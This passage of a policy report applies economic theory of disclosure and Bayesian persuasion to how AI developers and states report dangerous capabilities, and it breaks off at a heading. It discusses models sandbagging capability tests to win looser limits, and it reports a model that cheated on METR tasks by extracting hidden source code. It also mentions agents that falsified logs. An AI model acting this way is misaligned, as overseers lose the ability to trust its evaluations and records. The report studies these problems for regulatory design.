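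*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) examined reports from 54 African countries between 1980 and 2002. Relative to the earlier trend, the share of countries reporting any meningitis fell by about 5 percentage points a year under the Saudi rule and rose by about 6 a year under the vaccine scheme. Measles reports showed no similar changes. With measles as a control, the fall shrank to about 3 points a year and was only weakly significant, while the rise persisted.

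Reports fell mostly in countries outside the "meningitis belt", where outbreaks had been smaller and a claim of no outbreak was more believable. If vaccination had simply reduced the disease, reports from the worst-hit countries should have dropped as well. WHO also standardised its reporting methods when the vaccine scheme began, which could explain part of the later rise. Laxminarayan and colleagues caution that observational data cannot prove causation.

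### Publishing without the state's consent

SARS led WHO's members to finish revising the International Health Regulations, their agreement on reporting and controlling outbreaks. They adopted the new version in 2005, and it took effect in June 2007. Previously, WHO could collect rumours and press reports but needed the affected state's confirmation before it could publish. The new rules let it use unofficial sources. They also let it alert other states if the affected one fails to cooperate and the danger is large enough.

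In Ge's model, this matters most to politically isolated states. A country with close ties to the major Western powers expects plenty of help and few bans, so it reports anyway. An isolated country expects little help and many bans, and reports only because WHO would otherwise publish the news itself.

Ge tested this on WHO's published outbreak reports for 151 countries from 1996 to 2019. Ge measured a country's isolation by how differently it votes from the United States in the UN General Assembly. After the reform, reports rose more for countries whose votes differed more from those of the United States. Each extra unit of voting distance was associated with roughly 8% to 38% more reports, depending on the statistical controls. Ge added one to every annual count because about three quarters of them were zero. Voting distance from China or Russia had no such effect.

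These counts are an imperfect measure of how candid governments are, because WHO writes the reports and no longer needs a government's permission to publish them. Ge excluded reports that gave no sign of government cooperation, and the result held. WHO also chooses which outbreaks to publish, so the record is incomplete, as Quah, Jin and Hammer (2026) warn in *Reporting trends and seasonality in the World Health Organization's Disease Outbreak News*. Ge dates the reform from 2005, two years before it took effect, arguing that states had already seen WHO override a government during SARS.

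The added openness may have left isolated states, which have the most to fear from reporting, no better off. In Ge's model, these states receive neither bans nor help before the reform, and strong bans with little help after it. Ge doesn't measure whether this happened.

Most of the differences between outbreaks and AI suggest that developers would be less candid than states. An outbreak first harms people in the country that has to report it, while most victims of a dangerous AI system may live elsewhere. No government wants an outbreak, but a dangerous capability may be what makes a model valuable. Outbreaks are also hard to hide because they are hard to contain. WHO heard about SARS from hospitals in Hong Kong, Singapore and Hanoi. An AI laboratory can keep a model inside its own building, so an assessment body might hear of it only from an employee willing to talk.

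### Can governments make it cheaper to admit danger?

A developer that tells a government about a dangerous capability risks a halt, but the report could also become evidence in a lawsuit, or a leak could show rivals what is possible. If the law defines dangerous capabilities vaguely, a company may keep quiet because it doubts that legal protections cover its report. Another may report every trivial result because it fears punishment for leaving something out.

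Governments could respond to an admission with something milder than a halt. The table compares the halt that costs 50 with three hypothetical alternatives. It assumes that each measure reduces harm to the developer in the same proportion as harm to everyone else, and that all dangerous systems do equal harm to the public.

| Response to an admission | Cost to the developer | Harm it removes | Share that admits danger | Harm prevented across all dangerous systems |
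|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full halt | 50 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Heavy restrictions | 30 | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Light restrictions | 20 | 60% | 67% | 40% |
| Well-targeted restrictions | 20 | 80% | 75% | 60% |

Heavy restrictions do not make developers more candid than a halt does, because they reduce what a developer loses and what it gains from reporting equally. Light restrictions persuade more developers to come forward but still prevent less harm than the halt, which is the main objection to weakening consequences. Only the well-targeted restrictions improve both candour and harm prevention, and they require governments to know how to remove most of the danger at little loss to the developer. Governments may have no such option for a system that might escape human control.

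The table also assumes that governments keep to the milder measure. But once a developer admits that its system is dangerous, governments may prefer to halt it after all. Developers that foresee this will stay quiet. Worsnop (2017) argues in *Provoking Barriers* that states likewise hide outbreaks because others cannot credibly promise not to overreact.

A written rule may not solve this. The revised health regulations require states to use measures no more restrictive than necessary, but *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*, written soon after the revision, doubted that states would comply. During the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic, 47 states imposed trade or travel barriers against WHO's advice. Worsnop (2016), in *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations*, argues that governments used these barriers as political cover at home. WHO's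 declaration of an emergency is a yes-or-no finding, and *Provoking Barriers* argues that it may prompt more barriers when states can ignore WHO's advice with few consequences. A government under public pressure after an AI scare might break a promise of leniency just as easily.

Compensation leaves the halt in place but pays the developer for part of its loss. If a halt costs 70 and governments pay 20 to any developer that admits its system is dangerous, the net cost is 50 and half of the developers with dangerous systems come forward again. The payment must stay below 70, or developers with harmless systems would claim to be dangerous to collect it. Even a smaller payment makes it less costly to build a dangerous system. The meningitis scheme avoided both problems fairly well, since countries had to document their cases and received vaccine, which is of little use without an outbreak. It's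 hard to think of an equivalent for AI. Help securing or repairing the model comes closest, but it would be worth much less to a developer that still had to stop.

Governments could also protect developers that report early, for instance by shielding them from liability for what they disclose. Suppose 50 of the 70 comes from the halt and 20 from expected lawsuits. Protection from the lawsuits would then encourage honesty as much as the payment would, without weakening the halt. But victims would lose a claim to damages, and fear of lawsuits is one reason developers are careful. Limiting the protection to dangers reported before they cause harm would preserve more of that fear.

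A halt can also rest on a limit on training computation rather than on what developers report about capabilities. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a ban, led by the US and China, on training any new model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Inspectors would verify compliance by tracking and monitoring AI chips. A developer couldn't escape the limit by calling its model harmless. However, the amount of computation is only a rough guide to danger. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training produces dangerous capabilities and that better algorithms make models trained at the limit more capable over time, so they set the limit low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already public when they wrote, took about four times as much computation as the ban would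 allow.

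## What should governments infer when a developer or state stays silent?

A developer can stay silent about a danger because admitting it could lead to a halt, and denying it could later get the developer caught lying. How well this works depends on what governments conclude from the silence. Under certain conditions they should assume the worst, and a developer that expects this will usually do better to speak.

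### How silence unravels

Suppose every developer has tested its system and measured its danger on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Developers can withhold their results but can't forge them. Governments restrict each system in proportion to how dangerous they believe it is, and developers want as little restriction as possible.

If every developer stayed silent, governments would assume the average danger, 0.5. Any developer with a result below 0.5 would then gain by disclosing it. The remaining silent developers would have results between 0.5 and 1, so governments should assume 0.75 for them. Developers between 0.5 and 0.75 would then gain by disclosing too, and the assumed danger would rise to 0.875, then 0.938, and so on. Only a developer at exactly 1 has nothing to gain from disclosure. Economists call this process unraveling. It can happen all at once, because a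 developer that can follow the reasoning to its end will disclose immediately.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved this for a salesman who earns more when the buyer buys more. The salesman has several pieces of data about his product, and he can conceal any of them or describe them vaguely, but he can't misreport them. Sanford Grossman made essentially the same argument in a 1980 working paper on warranties, which Milgrom credits, and published it in 1981.

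In equilibrium, no developer looks more dangerous than it is, because any developer that did would show its result. Governments' beliefs are also right on average, because they fit how developers behave. If some developers looked safer than they are and none looked more dangerous, governments would underestimate the danger on average. So no developer looks safer than it is, and governments judge even silent developers correctly.

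Unlike cheap-talk games, this game has no uninformative equilibrium, because Milgrom requires the buyer to act in his own interest after any report. A buyer might sensibly ignore a seller's unproven claims, but ignoring proof would go against his interest.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The salesman then shows the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes everything left out is no better than the worst item shown. A regulator that receives ten comparable results from a developer known to have run forty tests should likewise assume the other thirty look no safer than the worst of the ten.

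### What has to be true for this to work

Disclosure has to do little harm to the developer. If showing a result hurts a developer as much as looking 0.1 more dangerous would, developers with a danger level above 0.8 stay silent, and governments infer a level of 0.9 from silence. For AI the harm can be large, because evidence that a model can break into a certain kind of server may also show others how to do it, or reveal a trade secret.

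Governments also have to either tighten restrictions as the believed danger rises or restrict silent developers by default. Suppose they only halt systems they believe to be above 0.65. If every developer stays silent, governments assume 0.5 and let every system continue, including the dangerous ones. Even a developer with a result of 0.1 then gains nothing by showing it. In a second equilibrium, every developer below 0.65 shows its result and governments halt the silent ones. Governments can steer developers towards this equilibrium by making a satisfactory result a condition of continuing.

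To interpret silence, governments must also know what the silent developer or state wants them to believe. Suppose states' capabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, half of states want to look weak and half want to look strong, and nobody can tell which is which. States that want to look weak hide capabilities above 0.5, and states that want to look strong hide those below 0.5. Half of all states stay silent, and their average capability is 0.5, the same as the average for all states, so governments learn nothing about a state's capability from its silence. The same could happen with a company that is trying to attract investors and reassure regulators at the same time.

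Finally, governments have to know that the reporter has something to disclose. As Milgrom admits, his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggested treating the amount of data the salesman has as uncertain, but left that work to others.

### When nobody knows whether there was a test

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. In his model, investors don't know whether a manager has any information. Managers disclose good news and withhold bad news, so investors can't tell those hiding bad news from those with no news. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* points out that assuming the worst about every silent seller would be a mistake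 in this setting, because some have nothing to disclose and cannot prove it.

In the AI example, let q be the share of developers that hold test results, and suppose that having a result is unrelated to how dangerous the system is. Developers with danger above some cut-off c stay silent. A developer exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent between speaking and staying silent, so c must equal the average danger of all silent developers, tested and untested:

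c = [(1 − q) × 0.5 + q × (1 − c) × (1 + c)/2] ÷ [(1 − q) + q × (1 − c)]

This simplifies to

c = (1 − √(1 − q)) ÷ q

The cut-off is 0.586 if half of the developers have results, and rises to 0.760 if 90% do. Milgrom's proof fails here because one of its steps is that no developer looks more dangerous than it is. An untested developer has an expected danger of 0.5, but governments treat its danger as 0.586 or 0.760, and it has no result to correct them with.

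| Developers with results | Cut-off for silence | Disclose, per 100 developers | Hide a result, per 100 | Have no result, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.586 | 29 | 21 | 50 |
| 75% | 0.667 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 90% | 0.760 | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| 99% | 0.909 | 90 | 9 | 1 |
| 100% | 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

A duty to test therefore achieves part of what a duty to disclose would. When the share of developers with test results rises from 50% to 90%, more than twice as many disclose voluntarily, and governments treat the silent ones more strictly. But about as many developers hide a result as before, and they always have the most dangerous systems. A duty to test works best when almost no developer can escape it, since a developer would voluntarily disclose a result of 0.95 only if 99.7% of developers had results.

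A duty to disclose also needs a duty to test, because on its own it can discourage testing. Developers that can test in secret gain from testing, because they can publish good results and hide bad ones. If half of developers have tested, governments' estimate of danger averages 0.414 for a tested developer and 0.586 for an untested one. A developer that must publish every result loses this advantage. Its estimated danger averages 0.5 whether or not it tests, provided governments don't hold a lack of testing against it. The cost of testing, or the fear that one bad result will trigger a halt, is then enough to stop it from testing.

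A regulator can check that a test took place more easily than what it found, because a large test leaves computing records and invoices. But a developer could satisfy a duty to test by running a test that is unlikely to find anything.

### Why a failed test proves so little

A developer can prove that its system has an ability by demonstrating it to observers, but can hardly prove that the system lacks one. If a model fails to break into a protected server under supervision, the observers know only that it failed this time, with these instructions and this number of attempts.

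*Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) studies situations in which what a party can claim depends on what is true. A weightlifter who can lift 100 kilograms can pass for someone who can lift only 60, but not the other way round. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) builds on this work and applies the asymmetry to AI systems, which in its model can hide capabilities but not fake them. The AI system itself does the reporting in that model, but the asymmetry also holds for the company or state that owns it.

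Decision-makers can therefore challenge exaggeration by asking for a demonstration. A state that boasts of a powerful cyber model to deter a rival can either show what the model does or explain its refusal. Secrecy might be a good reason to refuse, but the boast is then cheap talk again. Decision-makers can't test a claim of weakness the same way, because a developer that says "our model can't do this" can agree to every demonstration and let the model fail each time.

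In this report's first example, 20 of 100 systems were above a danger threshold. Suppose a properly run test detects such a system 70% of the time and never wrongly flags a harmless one. If every developer runs the test properly, a system that doesn't show the ability is dangerous with probability 6 ÷ 86, or 7%. After four independent failures, this falls to 0.2%. Now suppose half of the developers with dangerous systems sandbag so thoroughly that no test detects anything. The probability is then 14% after one failed test and 11.2% after four. Further tests can't bring it below 10 ÷ 90, or 11.1%, because repeating a test makes chance misses less likely but doesn't reveal sabotage. This limit equals the probability the government assigned in the first example when half of the developers with dangerous systems lied.

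Bergemann and colleagues show when testing is still worthwhile. In their sandbagging example, an AI system takes actions on a numerical scale, and a more capable system can reach higher ones. The system tends to overshoot what its human overseer wants by some amount, called its bias. The overseer tests the system, then caps its actions, for instance by limiting its spending or the tools it may use. An overseer who knew the bias would set the cap at 1 minus the bias, or leave the system uncapped if it couldn't reach that high.

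If more capable systems are less biased, the ideal cap rises with capability. A capable system then gains nothing by failing the test, and the overseer does as well as if it knew the system's true capability. If more capable systems are more biased, the ideal cap falls with capability. In one of the paper's examples, a system with capability 1.0 has a bias of 0.30 and should get a cap of 0.70, while a system with capability 0.8 has a bias of 0.22 and should get 0.78. The more capable system does better by failing a few tests to get the looser cap. Testing therefore doesn't help the overseer, which can do no better than set one cap for every system, about 0.75 if capabilities are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.

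Halt triggers have the same flaw, because a low score allows more freedom than a high one. A limit on training computation, such as the one Scher and colleagues propose, works more like the single cap, since no test score can loosen it.

A developer may also report a low score in good faith. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models underperformed on tests of dangerous capabilities while maintaining their general scores, and others in which models could tell tests from real use far more often than chance. If a model underperforms without its developer's knowledge, the developer's silence about the ability isn't deceptive, though the danger is the same. Bergemann and colleagues mention injecting a little noise into a model to draw out hidden abilities, but they suggest only that this might deter certain kinds of sandbagging.

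Evidence from outside the test may help more. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends this approach to long-term relationships and separates verification, which limits the claims a party can substantiate, from monitoring, which produces evidence about what the party can do or does. If a model scored poorly on programming tests but wrote much of its developer's software, the company's own records would reveal the discrepancy. A regulator would need access to those records, which outside audits may not provide.

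### Do people read silence sceptically enough?

Unraveling depends on readers drawing the harshest conclusion that silence justifies. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game in which a sender chose whether to reveal information to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld closely followed what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about undisclosed information, at least without repeated feedback.

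So the players who stayed silent had judged their readers correctly. In the AI example, if every developer is known to have a test result, silence should unravel completely. But suppose governments estimate the danger of a silent developer's system as halfway between the naive reading, 0.5, and the correct one. Every developer whose system has a danger above 0.667 then stays silent, which hides a third of all results. These systems have an average danger of 0.833, but governments treat them as if it were 0.667.

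Repeated feedback may correct this, but a more recent experiment gives reason for doubt. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) paid 330 people to make 30 decisions each about whether skin images showed cancer, whether to approve loans and whether hotel reviews were fake. Participants could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, 30%, 60% or 90% of the systems were bad. After every decision, participants learned whether it had been correct.

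Some groups saw only the systems' names. They overestimated the number of bad systems when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and their estimates didn't improve significantly over the 30 rounds. Other groups also saw an accuracy label. A low score always meant a bad system, but a third of the bad systems also had a high score. Participants who saw the label delegated about as often as those who didn't, but they chose better systems. This gave them about 1.2 more correct answers per ten-decision task when 30% of the systems were bad, about 0.8 more when 60% were, and no significant gain when 90% were.

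In another group, 90% of the systems were bad, but people saw enough to identify the good one every time. They still delegated only 58% of their decisions. Better disclosure helped people avoid bad systems but didn't get them to make full use of a good one.

The experiment doesn't test how people read strategic silence, because the researchers decided what each group would see and no seller chose to hide anything. The participants were ordinary internet users, and a ministry with analysts might do better. Still, the results suggest that even immediate feedback may not be enough to teach people how much bad quality they are facing. A government usually waits much longer to find out what a silent developer knew, and may never find out.

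### Models in internal use

The weeks between an AI model's first internal use and its announcement fit Dye's model well, because outsiders don't know whether there is anything to disclose. Suppose a company announces a new model every 26 weeks and uses each one internally for the last six weeks before the announcement, the minimum that Maheshwari and colleagues give for Mythos Preview. In a randomly chosen week, the chance that the company has a stronger model than the public knows about is 6 ÷ 26, or 23%. If companies always stay silent during this period, whatever the model can do, their silence leaves the estimate at 23% and provides no information about danger. A government that treated such routine silence as an admission would make the opposite mistake from the players in the laboratory.

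A government can infer more from silence when the developer or state usually reports. If a developer has published results from the same biology test for its last three models and leaves them out for the fourth, the government knows that the test exists and that the developer can run it. Probably nearly all such developers have a result for the new model, so the government should read the omission almost as harshly as Milgrom's buyer would. If the developer has replaced the test with a better one, it can say so and publish the new result.

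Regulators can create such habits by requiring a company to file a short dated statement every month, even when it has no new model to report. To hide a model, the company would then have to file a false statement, which records of the model's use could later disprove. Maheshwari and colleagues think that reports on internal use can generally concentrate on a company's most capable or riskiest internal model, which would keep the burden modest. Monthly statements could also work between states. If either side uses an incident channel only when it chooses to, a month without messages might mean that nothing happened, that nobody noticed an incident or that someone decided not to report it. A monthly message saying "nothing to report" would still be cheap talk, but a state that hid an incident could no longer claim that nobody had asked.

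### Reports that come late

A developer that reports an incident weeks afterwards may have just discovered it, or may have waited to see whether anyone else would discover it. Dye's model can be extended to cover both possibilities. Suppose many developers have each had an incident visible from outside, such as a break-in, but governments don't know how serious each one was. Severity is spread evenly from 0 to 1. After one week, half of the developers have worked out how severe their incident was, and after a month, 90% have.

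At the end of the first week, developers that know their incident was worse than 0.586 stay silent. By the end of the month, fewer silent developers can plausibly say they are still investigating, and the cut-off has risen to 0.760. Incidents above that level remain unreported. Developers that hid incidents between the two cut-offs in the first week now report them, as do developers that have since learned their incident was below 0.760. The average severity is 0.29 in the early reports and 0.45 in the late ones. About 22% of the late reports come from developers that already knew the severity in the first week.

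In this example, a late report is worse news on average than an early one, but most late reporters have done nothing wrong. Governments can put more pressure on those that are withholding information by gathering their own, because a developer can't claim ignorance of what others already know. China's government, for instance, confirmed the SARS outbreak only after the Hong Kong press had reported it.

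The wording of a reporting deadline matters for the same reason. If the deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, the developer can gain time by investigating slowly or by leaving the question with junior staff to delay official discovery. If it runs from the day of the incident, honest developers can miss it because they couldn't have known about the incident. A regulator could ask for both dates, with supporting logs and messages. Even those records may not settle the matter, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified logs, and a developer can report late because its own records were wrong.

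## Can the choice of test bias a finding without anyone lying?

A developer that commits to publishing every result still influences what governments learn if it chooses the tests. This kind of influence is called Bayesian persuasion, and it works even if the developer knows no more than the governments do when it picks the tests.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow 2011) introduces its model with a prosecutor who wants convictions whatever the facts. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The law obliges the prosecutor to report everything he finds, but he decides whom to question and which forensic tests to order. A fully accurate investigation would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. Out of 100 defendants, the investigation that gets him the most convictions incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30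 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is therefore guilty with probability one half, and the judge convicts all 60. She knows that he designed the investigation to get convictions, but she can't do better with the evidence she has.

### A test that clears too many systems

In an invented AI example, a system has a 0.5 chance of being over a danger line. Governments clear it if they put that chance at 0.2 or less, and otherwise block it. Nobody, including the developer, knows yet whether the system is over the line, and the developer wants it cleared either way. A system passes the test if it doesn't show the dangerous ability.

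Without a test, governments clear nothing. With a perfect test, they clear the safe half. The developer's best test passes every safe system and a quarter of the dangerous ones, perhaps because it allows too few attempts for some of them to show what they can do. Out of 100 systems, 50 safe ones and 12.5 dangerous ones pass, so

belief in danger after a pass = 12.5 ÷ 62.5 = 0.2

That is just low enough, and governments clear 62.5% of systems. Every published result is true, and governments know exactly how the test works.

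The developer can't make governments more optimistic on average. Their posterior is 0.2 after a pass and 1 after a failure, which averages to the prior of 0.5 (0.625 × 0.2 + 0.375 × 1). Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only constraint, so for any set of posteriors that averages to the prior, some test produces it. The developer gains because governments would block a system at a belief of 0.5 anyway, so it loses nothing when a failure raises the belief to 1. Raising the belief that far after a failure allows the developer to design the test so that a pass lowers it only just enough for governments to allow the system.

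Governments do no better by relying on the developer's test than by blocking every system. With a tolerance of 0.2, clearing a dangerous system again counts as four times as bad as blocking a safe one. If they block everything, they block 50 safe systems, a loss of 50. If they rely on the test, they clear 12.5 dangerous systems, which is also a loss of 50 (12.5 × 4).

Stricter governments get a better test, because the developer has to offer more to win clearance:

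| Highest belief in danger that governments accept | Dangerous systems that pass | Systems cleared, per 100 | Dangerous systems cleared, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 52.6 | 2.6 |
| 0.10 | 11% | 55.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.20 | 25% | 62.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.40 | 67% | 83.3 | 33.3 |

With cheap talk, more information gets through when the two sides' interests are closer. Here a more tolerant government has interests closer to the developer's but learns less, and Kamenica and Gentzkow note that better alignment can have this effect. Governments could therefore gain by announcing a stricter standard than they really hold. If those with a true tolerance of 0.2 insisted on 0.05, their loss would fall from 50 to about 10.5. But they would have to keep to the stricter standard. Once a system has passed a test that leaves the danger at 0.15, they would rather clear it, and a developer that expects this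 will run the weaker test. An overly strict standard might also be impossible to meet with any available test.

### Finding the best test on a graph

Kamenica and Gentzkow solve such problems with a graph. The horizontal axis shows the probability that governments assign to danger, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis shows the developer's chance of clearance. That chance is 1 for probabilities up to 0.2 and 0 above that.

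A test with two possible results moves the prior belief that the system is dangerous to one of two posteriors, one lower and one higher. On the graph of clearance against belief, a straight line joins the points at these posteriors, and its height at the prior is the developer's chance of clearance with that test. With a prior of 0.5, a perfect test gives posteriors of 0 and 1 and a 0.5 chance of clearance. Raising the lower posterior from 0 to 0.2 increases that chance to 0.625, but if it goes above 0.2, the developer never gets clearance. Reducing the higher posterior from 1 also lowers the chance.

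The general method, which economists call concavification, is like stretching a string tightly over the top of the graph. Here the string is flat from 0 to 0.2, then slopes in a straight line to zero at a belief of 1. Its height at the prior is the best result any test can give the developer, and the ends of the straight segment containing that point are the posteriors that the best test produces.

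If the prior probability that a system is dangerous is already below 0.2, governments clear it by default, and a test can only hurt the developer. Developers therefore have the least reason to test the systems that everyone presumes to be safe.

The shape of the graph also depends on how governments respond. If they tightened restrictions in proportion to their belief in danger, and the developer disliked each increase equally, the graph would be a straight slope and the string would lie on it everywhere. Every test would then be equally good for the developer on average, so the developer would have no reason to avoid an informative one. A halt trigger instead creates a sudden drop in the graph, which lets the developer gain from a lenient test.

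### How far test choices move real findings

Two assessments from 2026 give an idea of how much such choices matter in practice. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The tests consist of over 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The model often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The result depended on what METR did with those attempts:

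| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

If a halt trigger were set at 48 hours, the first estimate would be well below it and the other two above it. METR considered none of the figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can influence how often a model cheats, so part of the result may depend on choices made before scoring.

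Nothing suggests that METR picked a treatment to favour a conclusion. It already had a usual rule and published all three figures. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

The second case concerns ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which AI agents explore unfamiliar games and work out the rules without instructions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with another, the Provider Adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests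 and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The run with the Provider Adapter also cost less, at $19,000 instead of $26,000.

The harness affected the score more than the reasoning setting did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning switched off, 34 points more than in the standard harness with maximum reasoning. OpenAI gave the 99.9% figure in its launch announcement. Many reports then compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made this comparison without mentioning that the harnesses differed.

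Both of Astra's scores are accurate, and ARC Prize published them together. A company benefits from the higher score when it is selling a model, but would benefit from the lower one if it were close to a halt trigger. These incentives don't show why OpenAI preferred the adapter, and the company had already given a technical reason in July.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge knows how the investigation works, but many readers of the 7.8% comparison evidently didn't know which harness had produced which score. *Endogenous Persuasion with Costly Verification* (Felgenhauer, 2017) studies what happens when checking a test's design takes the decision-maker effort. In the model, communication breaks down if every result is public but the reporter can design the test freely. The clearance example suggests why. Governments gain nothing from the developer's best test, so they wouldn't make the effort to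 check it. But if they never check, the developer can use a test that every system passes, and governments should then ignore the result. A short list of approved designs would make checking easier and make it harder for the developer to use such a test.

### Running the test again in secret

So far the developer has committed to one test and to publishing its result. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcome is the same if the developer can withhold the result but not falsify it, as long as governments know which test it ran. Tests that nobody else knows about are a bigger problem.

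Suppose the developer secretly runs its test up to four times and publishes a pass if it gets one. If the runs are independent, a dangerous system now has a 68% chance of passing at least once. Governments that believe there was only one run clear 84 of every 100 systems, and 34 of those 84 are dangerous. Governments that know about the reruns estimate a 41% chance that a system with a published pass is dangerous, so they block every system. This leaves the developer worse off than if it could prove that it had run the test only once.

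The developer can respond with a stricter test. Suppose half of developers can run the test once, half can run it four times, and governments can't tell which is which. If each run passes only 11.5% of dangerous systems, a pass taken at face value implies about a 10% chance that the system is dangerous. Governments allow for hidden failures and estimate 20%, so they clear 62.5% of systems, the same share as with full commitment. Their estimate is right on average but wrong for each group. About 10% of cleared systems from developers with one run are dangerous, compared with about 28% from developers with four.

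Arieli and Stewart (2026) prove in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* that even if every test is secret and the developer chooses what to show, there is an equilibrium in which it does as well as with full commitment. This holds if governments can answer unexpected reports with a response that the developer likes no better than any outcome of its best test, and if every developer can run at least one test. In the clearance example, governments have to block developers that show nothing, or those with dangerous systems would keep quiet. If even a few developers can't run a test, governments will therefore block some safe systems too, and the developer can't do as well as with full commitment.

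*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a case in which the first test is public but the developer may run secret ones afterward. If governments can only clear or block the system, the extra tests need not matter. After a pass, the developer already has what it wants, and after a failure, governments know for certain that the system is dangerous.

This changes if governments have a third option, a restricted release, and the public test leaves them just willing to allow it. The developer could then secretly run a perfect test and publish it only if it shows that the system is safe. Governments that expect this will treat silence as evidence that the system is unsafe and may block it. If they know how many tests the developer can run, it can reassure them by running uninformative tests until none remain and publishing them all. If they are sufficiently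 unsure of the number, the developer does worse in every equilibrium than it would with full commitment. AI developers probably face this uncertainty, since outsiders can hardly know how many evaluations a laboratory could run in a week.

Arieli and Stewart's main result is more favourable to the developer partly because it allows governments to distrust even conclusive proof of safety that they didn't expect. When Arieli and Stewart rule out this distrust, and the developer's preferences don't depend on the truth, they need the same condition as Dai and colleagues to guarantee the developer its full-commitment payoff.

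Secret testing can leave governments better informed than public testing. Felgenhauer and Loerke (2017), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Private Experimentation*, compared public tests with secret ones that the reporter runs one after another and reveals selectively. In the equilibria they consider most relevant, secret testing makes persuasion less likely to succeed and gives the decision-maker better information. The decision-maker also makes better decisions when the reporter has more at stake.

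The cost of testing helps to explain this counterintuitive result. Suppose each run costs the developer 1 and clearance is worth 100. After a failure, the developer knows that its system is dangerous, and it will run the test again if the chance of a pass is above 1%. Governments should therefore trust a pass only if the test passes at most 1% of dangerous systems. The developer has to use such a test, and governments clear 50.5% of systems instead of 62.5%. If clearance were worth 1,000, the limit would be 0.1%. If runs were free and unlimited, governments could trust a pass only from a test that never passes a dangerous system.

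### Registering tests in advance

Medicine already has a way to limit secret testing. Leading medical journals consider a randomised trial only if its organisers registered it publicly before enrolling any patients. Kamenica and Gentzkow cite this as a real example of commitment. For an AI test, the organisers would have to register the model version, the harness, the number of attempts, the spending limit, the pass mark and how they would treat cheating. Governments would then ignore favourable results from unregistered tests.

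But a developer can still register a lenient test. Registration restores the commitment that produced 62.5% clearance, and Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no other way of communicating benefits the reporter more. A registry in which developers pick the tests could therefore leave governments with worse information than secrecy would, if those governments are as sceptical as the ones in Felgenhauer and Loerke's model. Probably few governments are that sceptical, given how often people in experiments interpret silence too generously. Registration most helps readers who would otherwise take a selected pass at face value.

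Developers may want a registry of test plans even if nobody enforces it. *Pre-registration and private experimentation* (Schnakenberg, Montgomery and Little) models a researcher who announces a plan before testing but remains free to ignore it. Without the announcement, many equilibria are possible, with very different amounts of selective testing. The researcher would do better in an equilibrium that limits selective testing than in the one with the most, because readers would believe more of the reported results. Announcing a plan tends to bring about the equilibrium that is best for the researcher, provided both sides understand the plan the same way. For AI tests, developers and regulators would first have to agree on what counts as one attempt or a standard harness.

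Drug companies' record suggests that a legal duty to report isn't enough. Dai and colleagues cite a study of 4,209 trials whose sponsors had to submit results to the US regulator in 2018 and 2019. Only about 41% of the trials met the one-year deadline. AI tests are also much easier to rehearse than drug trials. A company can't quietly run a large drug trial before registering it, because the trial needs hundreds of patients, but an AI developer can try ten versions of a test on its own computers and register the one its model passes. Registering the test before training ends would make this harder, although the developer could still rehearse on earlier versions of the model.

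A test registered that early may no longer suit the finished model. METR had a rule for handling cheating before it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated so much that METR didn't trust the resulting number. A registry should therefore accept additional tests and label them as unregistered, so that the developer or anyone else can explain why the planned test went wrong.

### Who should choose the test?

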